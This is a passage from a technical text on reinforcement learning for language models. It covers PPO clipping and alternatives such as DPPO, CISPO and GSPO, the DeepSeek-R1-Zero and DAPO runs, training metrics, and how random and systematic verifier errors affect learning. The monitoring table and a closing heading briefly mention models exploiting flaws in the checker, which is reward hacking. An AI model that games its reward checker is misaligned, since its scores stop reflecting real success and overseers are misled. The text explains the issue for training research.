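If the old policy chose a token 20% of the time and the new policy would choose it 30% of the time, the token appears in the batch only two-thirds as often as it would in responses from the new policy. A weight of $w_t = 1.5$ corrects for this. The program therefore maximizes the sum of $w_t \hat A_t$ over the tokens. The gradient of each term is $w_t \hat A_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, which is the ordinary policy gradient when $w_t = 1$.

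This corrects for the choice of the token, but not for any change in how often the new policy reaches the prefix. An exact correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in the response, but even 1,000 ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 21,000, so a few responses would dominate the batch. Researchers accept the approximation and try to keep the two policies close, within what they call a *trust region*.

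### PPO's clipped objective

PPO does this by removing the incentive to move a token's probability too far. For each token it maximizes

$$\min\big(w_t \hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(w_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit. With the common setting of ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. If the advantage is positive, the objective stops rising once the ratio passes 1.2, so the token's gradient is zero. If the advantage is negative, the gradient is zero once the ratio falls below 0.8. In every other case the usual update applies. For example, if a token with a positive advantage has become much less likely, the program can still raise its probability.

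A clipped token stops contributing to the gradient, but updates from other tokens can still change its probability, and one large step can carry the ratio well past the limit. Each new batch also resets the ratio to 1, so the limit doesn't restrict the total change over a run.

The limit also treats rare and common tokens very differently. Take two tokens with positive advantages:

| | Rare token | Common token |
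|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| New probability | 0.0125 | 0.99 |
| Ratio | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| Change in probability | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Gradient with a ratio limit of 1.2 | Zero | Unchanged |
| Gradient with an absolute limit of 0.05 | Unchanged | Zero |

The common token's probability changed 36 times as much, but PPO clips only the rare token. A token with an old probability above 0.83 can't exceed a ratio of 1.2, because its new probability can't exceed 1.

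The same thing happens in the other direction. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token whose probability falls from 99% to 80%. The ratio is 0.81, just inside the limit, but the combined probability of all the other tokens has risen from 1% to 20%.

### Limiting the absolute change

Their alternative is divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), the update rule that stabilized the critic experiments described earlier. It starts from the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others at a given prefix:

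$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\big| = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\,|w - 1|\,\big].$$

PPO thus estimates $2D$ from a single token when it checks how far the ratio is from 1, and this estimate is very noisy when the vocabulary contains many rare tokens. The simplest version of DPPO limits the change in the sampled token's probability to $d$, which is equivalent to limiting the ratio to $1 \pm d/\pi_{\text{old}}$. With $d = 0.05$, the upper limit is 6 for the rare token in the table and 1.06 for the common one. As in PPO, a token outside these limits loses its gradient only if the update would push it further from the old policy.

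Checking only the sampled token can miss a large change elsewhere. If the sampled token's probability stays at 0.1 while two other tokens swap probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the measured change is zero but $D$ is 0.3. Qi and colleagues also tried tracking the 20 most likely tokens, which worked about as well as checking only the sampled one.

Two kinds of experiment support the absolute limit. In the first, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and removed the ratio limits only for tokens whose old probability was below 0.1. The training reward rose considerably faster, so the limits had been holding back useful updates. In the second, they compared DPPO with GRPO and CISPO in five setups with models of 8 billion and 30 billion parameters. DPPO learned faster, scored higher on AIME problems and remained stable, while the other two methods often became unstable.

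*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) agrees that ratio limits are too strict for rare tokens and too loose for common ones. But the DPPO tests cited here come from two papers with the same lead author, so independent comparisons would be valuable.

The theory behind DPPO is less helpful for choosing a limit. Qi and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1 and responses of up to $T$ tokens, the true improvement is at least the estimated improvement minus $2T(T-1)D_{\max}^2$, where $D_{\max}$ is the largest distance at any prefix. With 1,000 tokens, the subtracted term exceeds 1, the largest possible improvement, once $D_{\max}$ is above about 0.0007. Useful limits are hundreds of times looser, so the threshold has to be set by experiment, although the proof does support limiting this distance.

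### Entropy collapse and rare tokens

A policy's *entropy* measures how evenly it spreads probability over the next token:

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s).$$

A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99% to 1% split has an entropy of 0.06. In the first runs of *DAPO*, entropy fell quickly and the responses in some groups became nearly identical. This *entropy collapse* can stop learning, because near-identical responses tend to earn the same reward and group methods learn from differences in reward within a group.

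To fix this, *DAPO* raises PPO's upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. The rare token in the table has a ratio of 1.25, so it now keeps its gradient. The effect compounds over a run. A token whose probability rose to the limit with every batch would go from 0.01 to 0.5 in 22 batches with a limit of 1.2, and in 16 with a limit of 1.28.

Entropy stayed much higher with the new limit, but accuracy on AIME 2024 rose only from 36% to 38%. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of prolonged training, also found that asymmetric limits helped preserve entropy. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls asymmetric limits the standard configuration.

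Qi and colleagues removed the limits, separately and together, for tokens with probabilities below 0.1. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but barely sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but entropy then collapsed, which is the reason *DAPO* gives for leaving that limit unchanged. Removing both worked best. Raising the upper limit alone therefore seems to preserve variety more than it speeds up learning.

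CISPO, which MiniMax developed for its M1 model, goes further and never sets a token's gradient to zero. It clips the ratio, treats the result as a fixed weight and multiplies the ordinary policy gradient by it. With a limit of 1.2, the rare token in the table keeps its gradient, with a weight of 1.2. Lambert explains the motive for this change, which is that a token that begins an important reasoning step may be rare at first, and PPO drops its gradient just as the policy starts to learn it.

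The drawback is that CISPO keeps updating a token even after its probability has moved too far. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, training with CISPO collapsed in a small stability test and again with a 30-billion-parameter model. Rare tokens need more room to change than PPO allows, but these results suggest that they still need some limit.

### When two programs disagree about the probabilities

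Most training systems use one program to generate responses quickly and another to compute gradients. Even with identical weights, the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token because they round numbers and order their calculations differently. This *training–inference mismatch* matters most for the probability ratios of rare tokens. If the sampling program gives a token a probability of 0.00001 and the training program gives it 0.00003, the ratio is 3 before any learning occurs.

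The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A tiny numerical difference can send a token to different subnetworks in the two programs. One remedy, rollout router replay, records which subnetworks each token used during sampling and reuses them in training. But in Qi and colleagues' main comparison, DPPO without replay outperformed GRPO and CISPO with it.

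#### Which probabilities to compare with

Qi and colleagues tested stability on the same 1,460 solvable problems used in the later critic study. Methods with no limit on updates collapsed even at a very low learning rate, as the gap between the training and sampling programs kept growing. Another method limited updates but measured them against the old policy's probabilities as recomputed by the training program, rather than against the sampling program's probabilities. It also collapsed, and making the same change to a stable DPPO run caused that run to collapse too. Qi and colleagues estimate that using the sampling program's probabilities also saves about 25% of the training compute, because it avoids the recomputation.

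In a further test, Qi and colleagues traced the collapse to a small number of updates. They started from an unstable method with no limit and blocked only updates that would further penalize a token whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This stabilized training, although such updates made up no more than 0.5% of the total. Blocking them only after a fall of at least 0.8 did not stabilize training.

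The result is good evidence for having a limit, but not for basing it on the absolute change in probability rather than the ratio. When a probability falls by 0.5 or more, the ratio of new to old is always 0.5 or less, so PPO's lower limit of 0.8 would have blocked the same updates if the ratio had been measured from the sampling program's probabilities.

#### Truncating or masking outliers

Another approach multiplies the gradient by the ratio between the two programs' probabilities and controls the extreme values. *Truncated importance sampling* caps the ratio at a constant. With a cap of 2, for example, a ratio of 8 becomes 2. Lambert calls it crucial for stabilizing modern training systems. But in Qi and colleagues' stability test, versions with truncation collapsed earlier than versions without it. They suspect that truncation mostly weakens the signal from rare tokens. Their test was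 small and used only one model, so it can't settle the disagreement.

IcePop, which the Ling team introduced for its trillion-parameter Ring-1T model, discards tokens with extreme ratios instead. It weights a token's gradient by the ratio if the ratio lies within a set band, and otherwise sets the gradient to zero. With a band from 0.5 to 5, a token with a ratio of 8 would have no influence on the update. The reasoning is that a token's gradient can't be trusted when the programs' probabilities for it differ that much.

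The strongest evidence for masking comes from the SAO experiments in the previous section, where a related mask that also covers outdated responses accounted for most of the gain over standard GRPO. However, masking mostly removes rare tokens, which may be the most important ones for the policy to learn.

#### One ratio for the whole response

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) avoids noisy token ratios by averaging them. It uses the geometric mean over all $T$ tokens in a response,

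$$w = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} w_t\Big)^{1/T},$$

and applies the same ratio and the same clipping decision to every token. Since the reward also applies to the whole response, the correction then works on the same scale as the reward. One token with a ratio of 20 among 999 tokens with a ratio of 1 gives a mean of only 1.003. A limit of 1.2 would almost never take effect, so GSPO needs much narrower limits than PPO.

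The averaging can also hide a harmful change. If one token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.50 and the other 999 stay the same, the mean ratio is 0.9993. GSPO's average would therefore barely change after the kind of update that caused the collapse in the stability test. Lambert notes that GSPO and CISPO came from organizations training large mixture-of-experts models, and that they may help less in small academic experiments. Qi and colleagues' main comparisons didn't include GSPO, so they don't show whether DPPO is better.

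### The drift penalty

Clipping limits the change since the last batch. The optional drift penalty from RLHF limits the change since the start of training, by subtracting β times the KL divergence between the policy and a frozen reference model. GRPO usually estimates the divergence from each sampled token as

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1.$$

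This estimate is zero when the probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If the policy has doubled a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.02, the estimate is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19. With the β of 0.001 that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the penalty is about 0.0002, far smaller than typical GRPO credits of around 1. DeepSeek weakened it further by replacing the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps.

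*DAPO* drops the penalty on the grounds that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning. This also removes a safeguard for skills that the reward doesn't measure. In the *Tülu 3* experiments, those skills generally got worse when the penalty was weaker.

### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run

DeepSeek's run, published in January 2025, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek had pretrained this model on 14.8 trillion tokens of text but had not applied supervised fine-tuning. For the run, DeepSeek used a short prompt to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between a pair of tags.

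The reward was the sum of two equally weighted rule-based scores, one for a correct answer or a program that passed its tests, and one for using the tags. Neither score specifically rewarded long reasoning, reflection or a particular method.

DeepSeek sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. It generated 8,192 responses at a time, 16 per question, and split them at random into 16 batches, with one update per batch. By the last update, the policy had already changed 15 times since generating the responses. The learning rate was 0.000003.

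*DeepSeek-R1* doesn't give R1-Zero's clipping limit, but the first reinforcement-learning stage of its successor, R1, used an ε of 10. This set the limits on the ratio at −9 and 11. The lower limit had no effect because a ratio is never negative, and the upper one applied only when a token's probability rose more than elevenfold. DeepSeek found that smaller values of ε cut off the gradient for many tokens and reduced performance, while larger ones risked instability. This fits the case against PPO's usual limits but is hard to reconcile with Qi and colleagues' finding that large falls in probability cause collapse. DeepSeek's model and training system were very different from theirs, which may explain why R1's training didn't collapse despite having no effective lower limit.

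Over 10,400 updates, R1-Zero's average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the final figure to 86.7%. Responses grew steadily longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. A later section discusses how much of this behaviour was new.

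Accuracy and response length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. These increases reflect the changed setting as well as learning. Some responses had presumably been cut off before they reached an answer.

The run had side effects. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a response, and its reasoning was hard to read. It also stayed weak at tasks the reward didn't cover. It scored 46.6 on IF-Eval, which tests instruction following, while the finished R1 scored 83.3.

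To fix these problems, DeepSeek first trained R1 on thousands of readable examples and then rewarded it for the share of words in the target language. The language reward slightly reduced performance. An early version of R1 scored 59.0% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek attributed the low score to the small number of examples, and later stages raised it to 79.8%.

### An open run from 2025

DeepSeek released R1-Zero's weights but not its training code or data. The team behind *DAPO*, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, released both in March 2025. Their first attempt with ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B reached 30% on AIME 2024, whereas DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same starting model. They then added one technique at a time:

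| Cumulative changes | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore truncated responses | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit to 1.28 | 38% |
| Penalize very long responses gradually | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight | 42% |
| Replace groups with uniform rewards | 50% |

The final run needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek's. The table is better evidence for the whole recipe than for any single row, because each gain depends on the changes made before it. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems. The team repeated the test 32 times, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the differences between training runs, so gains of one or two points may be due to chance.

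Like DeepSeek, they sampled 8,192 responses at a time and made 16 updates from them. In a sign of changing practice, they dropped the drift penalty, used asymmetric clipping and filtered out groups of responses that provided no learning signal.

They also rewrote the problems so that every answer was an integer. For instance, they changed a problem with the answer 11 − 2√6 to request $k + m + n$, where the original answer is written as $k - m\sqrt{n}$. The new answer is 19. This avoids most errors in parsing answers, but a wrong expression is also accepted if its numbers add up to 19.

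The length penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens and then rises linearly to 1 at 20,480, the maximum. Before the penalty is subtracted, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct response of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5. Even at the maximum length, a correct response earns 0, which is more than any wrong one.

Recipes from 2026 keep much of this but handle old or mismatched data differently. For example, SAO trains on responses as they finish and masks unreliable tokens, and the later critic study by Qi and colleagues replaces PPO's ratio limits with DPPO.

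### What to monitor

A rising training reward is not enough to show that a run is healthy. *DAPO* reports that the final training reward often had little correlation with accuracy on held-out problems. Several other measurements help to locate a fault:

| Measurement | What failure looks like | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | Stalls or falls while the training reward rises | Overfitting, or a flaw in the checker that the model exploits |
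| Response length | Collapses early, or keeps growing without a gain in accuracy | A badly initialized critic, or a loss that penalizes long wrong answers too little |
| Entropy | Drops towards zero and responses become alike, or climbs and they turn into gibberish | Clipping limits that are too tight for rare tokens, or too little penalty for long, repetitive text |
| Uniform groups | A growing share of groups are all correct or all wrong | Problems that are now too easy or still too hard, or entropy collapse |
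| Ratio outliers | Ratios far from 1, especially before the first update on a batch | Mismatch between the two programs, or outdated responses |
| Truncated responses | A growing share reach the maximum length | A limit that is too low, or repetitive text |

Most of these metrics have no single healthy value. Response length can stall or fall for a while in a successful run, so *DAPO* considers it together with held-out accuracy. *DAPO* also reports that a slow rise in entropy was associated with better performance.

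The ratio is easiest to interpret before the first update. If the batch is fresh and the two programs agree, every ratio is exactly 1, so any deviation measures the mismatch between them. The absolute difference in probability is also worth recording, because a ratio of 3 on a very rare token may be harmless, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.50 is not.

Uniform groups and truncated responses can both distort a run without obviously changing the reward. If 60% of 512 groups are uniform, only about 205 contribute to the update, so the gradient is noisier even though the nominal batch size is the same. Truncation can cause sound but unfinished reasoning to be scored as a failure. Reading a sample of the truncated responses shows whether the model needs a higher token limit or is repeating itself.

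## What checking errors do when the model cannot exploit them

A run can look normal on most of these measurements even when the verifier misgrades some responses. The damage depends heavily on which responses the errors affect. An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the response is truly correct. It is *systematic* if the probability also depends on the prompt, as with a wrong answer key, or on the form of the response, as when a checker can't parse an answer given in degrees. Gupta and Joshi adopt this distinction from Egashira and colleagues. The next section covers systematic false positives that the policy can learn to trigger.

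### How random errors scale the gradient

Write $r^*$ for the reward that a perfect verifier would give and $\tilde r$ for the reward that the policy receives. With random errors, a correct response earns a reward with probability $1-\rho^-$ and a wrong one with probability $\rho^+$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the average reward is $\rho^+ + Jp$. Subtracting this average leaves an expected credit of $J(r^*-p)$, which is $J$ times the credit from a perfect verifier. The expected gradient shrinks by the same factor and keeps its direction.

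The earlier verifier, with 5% false positives and 10% false negatives, has a $J$ of 0.85. On a prompt with a 25% success rate, a correct response has an expected credit of +0.64 instead of +0.75, and a wrong one has −0.21 instead of −0.25.

$J$ describes only the average update. Errors also add noise, so a precise gradient takes more responses. If each response's log-probability gradient has about the same length, the number needed grows by a factor of roughly

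$$\frac{q(1-q)}{J^2\,p(1-p)}, \qquad q = \rho^+ + Jp.$$

| True success rate | Factor with 10% false positives | Factor with 10% false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 98% | 1.1 | 6.6 |

$J$ is 0.9 throughout the table. On hard problems, false positives do much more harm than false negatives because there are so many wrong responses to accept. On problems the policy has nearly mastered, the reverse is true.

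This may explain a result in *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026). A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks with a clean verifier, 47.8% with 10% false negatives, and 46.8% with 10% false positives.

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

GRPO also divides each credit by the group's standard deviation, which errors change as well. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the expected gap between the credits of correct and wrong responses is then

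$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

With the 5% and 10% error rates, the gap on a prompt with a 50% success rate falls from 2.0 to 1.7, or 85% of its clean value, as $J$ alone would predict. On a prompt with a 2% success rate, it falls from 7.1 to 3.4, or 48%. Errors therefore remove much of the extra weight that GRPO gives to hard problems. The divisor is always positive, so $J$ still determines the sign of the gap.

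### Positive, zero and negative J

Rad and colleagues turn this gap into a prediction about a whole run. In their simplest version, a response is either correct or wrong, groups are very large, and each update is small. With $\eta$ for the learning rate, the success rate changes over time as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\;p^2(1-p)^2.$$

If $J$ is positive, the success rate rises towards 1, however small $J$ is. If $J$ is zero, it does not change systematically, and if $J$ is negative, it falls towards 0. They call this "rate, not fate" because errors that leave $J$ positive change only the speed of learning.

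They tested the predictions on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with 10,239 Python problems, flipping test results at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. The model solved about 12.8% of the held-out problems before training.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
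| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change agrees with the theory in every row. But every error rate lowered the final accuracy, and the runs were too short to show whether noisy training would eventually reach the clean result.

The two rows with $J$ at 0.3 contradict one of the paper's explanations. Rad and colleagues cite them as support for their argument that learning finishes faster without false negatives, but the run without false negatives did worse. Their argument concerns prompts that the policy almost always solves, and this policy was far from that success rate. For a prompt with a 13% success rate, their formula gives a credit gap of 1.6 with only false negatives and 0.7 with only false positives, which matches the result.

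The last row is harder to explain because training with $J$ = −0.1 lowered accuracy by more than clean training raised it. At a 13% success rate, the predicted gap is only about −0.2 for $J$ = −0.1, compared with +3.0 for clean rewards. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer responses, which the program cut off and scored as zero, adding more false negatives.

### Errors shared by a whole group

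Errors with the same overall rate can do different amounts of damage depending on whether they affect single responses or whole groups. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compared the two kinds of error by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 MBPP problems and testing it on 90 others. One setup inverted the test results of all 16 responses to a prompt together, and another inverted each response's results independently.

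At a 10% error rate, the best validation score averaged 0.891 with whole-group errors and 0.864 with independent ones, compared with 0.900 for clean training. The 0.864 average comes from only two runs, but there is good reason to expect the difference. With rewards of 0 and 1, inverting all the rewards in a group reverses the sign of every credit. If this happens with probability $\epsilon$, the average credit is $(1-2\epsilon)$ times the clean credit. A group whose responses are all wrong still has equal rewards after inversion, so it causes no update.

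A group whose responses are all correct or all wrong should have no effect on the policy, but independent checking errors can give its responses different rewards. If all 16 responses are wrong and each has a 10% chance of being rewarded by mistake, the chance that at least one is rewarded is $1-0.9^{16}$, or 81%. If exactly one is, GRPO gives it a credit of +3.9, which adds noise to the policy update.

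Real errors probably lie between these two cases. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checking failures within groups of eight, though some of that correlation may reflect the difficulty of the prompt.

Plesner and colleagues ran whole-group errors at several rates, with three to six runs each. They averaged two late evaluations:

| Share of groups inverted | Late validation score |
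|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.355 |

The losses at error rates up to 20% are small but uncertain. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the data don't establish a safe error rate. The program also drew new errors each time a prompt came up, so no prompt had a permanently wrong reward.

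Gupta and Joshi cite this paper as advising developers to prioritize precision over recall, but its latest version says that the data do not establish this as a general rule. The experiment varied the false-positive and false-negative rates separately but applied each kind of error to whole groups. If the rates are 5% and 30%, a group keeps its credits with probability 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5%, has them reversed with probability 1.5%, and loses all differences in reward with probability 32%. Swapping the two rates gives the same probabilities, so the experiment could not have shown which error is worse. A separate penalty for missing code, which the errors did not affect, makes almost no difference to this argument.

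### Why other experiments seem to conflict

Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO and flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were flipped. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when 30% of the questions had flipped rewards.

$J$ is 0.2 at a 40% flip rate and 0.4 at 30%, so the model that failed had the better signal. The kind of error was the same, so the obvious difference is the model. Some Qwen models improve on MATH-500 even with random rewards, as a later section explains, so the 72.0% may be weak evidence of the signal's quality. A model that rarely succeeds also gets a noisier gradient at the same $J$, but the experiment doesn't show whether this caused the collapse.

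The effect of checking errors also depends on the training setup. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) found that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Its runs had a fixed length, a drift penalty and no limit on probability ratios. In a short test, restoring the limit raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points.

The drift penalty alone can turn slower learning into a permanent loss. Random errors multiply the expected reward by $J$ but leave the penalty unchanged, and

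$$J\,\mathbb{E}[r^*] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = J\Big(\mathbb{E}[r^*] - \frac{\beta}{J}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big).$$

Training with errors is therefore like clean training with a penalty $1/J$ times as strong. At a 40% flip rate, the penalty is effectively five times as strong, so the policy stops closer to where it started. Rad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for GRPO. A weaker penalty could close the gap with clean training, but more training would not.

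### Wrong labels

With a wrong answer key, every correct response to the prompt fails each time, so the false-negative rate is 1 and

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - 1 = -\rho^+.$$

Here $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong responses that match the key. If the key contains an arbitrary number, almost no responses match it and $J$ is close to zero. If the key contains a mistake that the policy makes in 40% of its wrong responses, $J$ is −0.4 and training reinforces the mistake.

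Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested this second case. They labelled problems with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's own supposedly wrong answers, then removed the labels that were actually correct, which left 12,769 problems. They trained the same model on mixtures of clean and wrong labels and tested it on five sets of competition problems.

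Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, by an average of 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%. With only wrong labels, the model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. It also earned an average reward 149% higher than with clean labels, because it already tended to produce the answers given by those wrong labels. This model's pass@k was below that of the untrained model for every $k$ above 1.

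At low error rates, the paper's results are compatible with those of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, although the paper's title suggests a sharp conflict. Wrong labels at a 10% rate lowered results by 1.5 points, while whole-group errors at the same rate lowered them by 0.6 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 3.0 to a gain of 1.8. The comparison is less direct at high rates because Zhu and Kang's largest losses come from labels that were all wrong, and Plesner and colleagues didn't test persistent errors.

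One result doesn't fit the analysis. Training on random integers as labels left accuracy 6.7–27.8 points below the untrained model's, even though $J$ should have been close to zero. This is possibly because a rare accidental match among 16 responses receives a credit of +3.9, so training strongly reinforces a few lucky guesses. Zhu and Kang did not test this explanation.

### Errors tied to the form of an answer

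False negatives that depend on the form of an answer can push the policy towards the forms the checker accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that switched to Chinese when the checker rejected answers in English, and another that learned to put its answers in a box. Once the policy has adapted, the error rate falls and learning can continue, although the adaptation may be unwelcome.

If the checker rejects every correct answer in some area, the policy has no accepted form of answer to move towards. Prompts in that area then cause no update, and accuracy there plateaus. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues observed such plateaus in their experiments.

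Systematic false positives can be nearly harmless if training doesn't make them more common. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhang's study of MBPP, the weak original tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on held-out problems. The share of false positives did not grow over 800 training steps.

### Correcting the reward for known error rates

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections for random errors. The *backward* correction estimates the true reward by inverting the formula for the expected reward:

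$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}.$$

If the checker accepts 5% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of correct ones, the corrected reward is 1.12 for an accepted response and −0.06 for a rejected one. A correct response then averages 0.9 × 1.12 − 0.1 × 0.06 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0. The correction requires knowing both error rates, and it makes the reward very noisy when $J$ is small. At $J$ = 0.1, the rewards for accepted and rejected responses are 10 apart.

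The *forward* correction needs only the false-negative rate. It multiplies a response's log-probability gradient by $\rho^-$ if the verifier accepted the response and by $\rho^- - 1$ if the verifier rejected it. A correct response then has an average weight of

$$(1-\rho^-)\,\rho^- + \rho^-(\rho^- - 1) = 0,$$

and a wrong one has an average weight of $-J$. The expected update makes wrong responses less likely, in the direction of the true gradient.

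To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected responses. If a checker accepts 600 responses and rejects 400, and the small model overturns 6 of 40 sampled rejections, there are about 60 false negatives among 660 correct responses, a rate of 9%. This estimate assumes that the small model is right and that the checker has no false positives.

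#### What the corrections change

If checking errors are random, as Cai and colleagues assume, the uncorrected policy gradient already has the right direction and is only shorter, although they motivate both methods by saying that noisy rewards bias it. The backward correction restores the gradient's length, which matters mainly for the balance with the drift penalty. Applying this correction before GRPO normalizes the rewards has no effect, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancel it. Cai and colleagues therefore pass the corrected value directly to the policy update.

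The forward weights equal $\tilde r - (1-\rho^-)$, the uncorrected reward minus a constant. The method is thus an ordinary policy gradient with a baseline of $1-\rho^-$. Changing this constant does not change the expected direction of the update, so a wrong estimate of the false-negative rate does no harm on average.

The corrections can still help by changing the noise or the treatment of uniform groups. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues' forward correction scored 31.2 when false negatives depended on the answer's format, compared with 20.4 without correction. GRPO makes no update when every response in a group is rejected. With the forward weights and a 10% false-negative rate, each response in such a group receives −0.9, which pushes the policy away from its current format. This push could explain the gain better than a corrected direction does. With real verifiers, the gain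 over a rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* also assumes that $J$ is positive. It estimates one pair of error rates for all prompts from a small calibration set. Gupta and Joshi report that it gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics.

#### Where they fail

A correction based on a single pair of rates can't repair wrong labels. Suppose half of the prompts have correct labels and a $J$ of 1, while the other half have wrong labels and a $J$ of −0.4. The average is 0.3, but multiplying every gradient by 1/0.3 makes the misleading ones larger too. A useful correction would require knowing which labels are wrong, and a developer who knew that could fix or remove them.

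Zhu and Kang trained with 50% wrong labels. The forward correction did not consistently outperform GRPO, even when given the true error rates. Neither did Dr. GRPO, DAPO or two other variants. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained with clean labels.

### Rechecking rejected answers

A second verifier can correct individual rewards without an estimate of the error rates. In *TinyV*, Xu and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck answers that the rules had rejected. Gupta and Joshi reported that this recheck improved scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step. Huang and colleagues combined rules with a model, which improved scores by 2.3 points and added 25.7% to training time.

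Such a verifier reduces false negatives at the risk of adding false positives, and a higher $J$ doesn't guarantee that the trade-off is worthwhile. Suppose the rules have no false positives and 10% false negatives, and the second verifier accepts 80% of the correct answers it checks and 5% of the wrong ones. The combined false-negative rate is 2% and the false-positive rate is 5%, so $J$ rises from 0.90 to 0.93.

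On a problem with a 2% success rate, 20 of 1,000 responses are correct. The rules alone reward 18 of them and no wrong responses. The combination rewards about 20 correct responses and 49 wrong ones. By the earlier formula, the combination would need 3.4 times as many responses as the rules alone to estimate the gradient equally precisely. At a 50% success rate, it would need about 5% fewer than the rules alone. The second verifier should therefore be tested for false positives on hard problems, but Gupta and Joshi note that *TinyV* doesn't report its verifier's false-positive rate.

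A checker that is more accurate on a fixed test isn't guaranteed to make training much better. Gupta and Joshi cite xVerify, a model verifier that classified answers far more accurately than Hugging Face's checker but raised the trained policy's score by only 0.8 points.

### Repairing labels and tests

A second verifier cannot catch an error in the answer key if it checks answers against that same key. Zhu and Kang studied this problem in BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. One researcher reviewed 600 sampled examples and corrected those with errors, another checked the corrections, and a third helped settle disagreements. They changed 372 examples (62%).

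They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. On a separately corrected test set, the models trained on the corrected data scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher. Models trained on the original data with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on the corrected data. This is strong evidence for repairing labels in a dataset where most of them are wrong, but repairing a cleaner dataset would probably help less.

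Repair doesn't have to cover every problem. In Zhang's MBPP study, the researchers used 16 sampled programs per task to predict which test suites would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false positives. The original tests had barely affected held-out accuracy, so the main benefit was that the training reward matched the model's real success rate more closely.

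## When the model learns to exploit the checker

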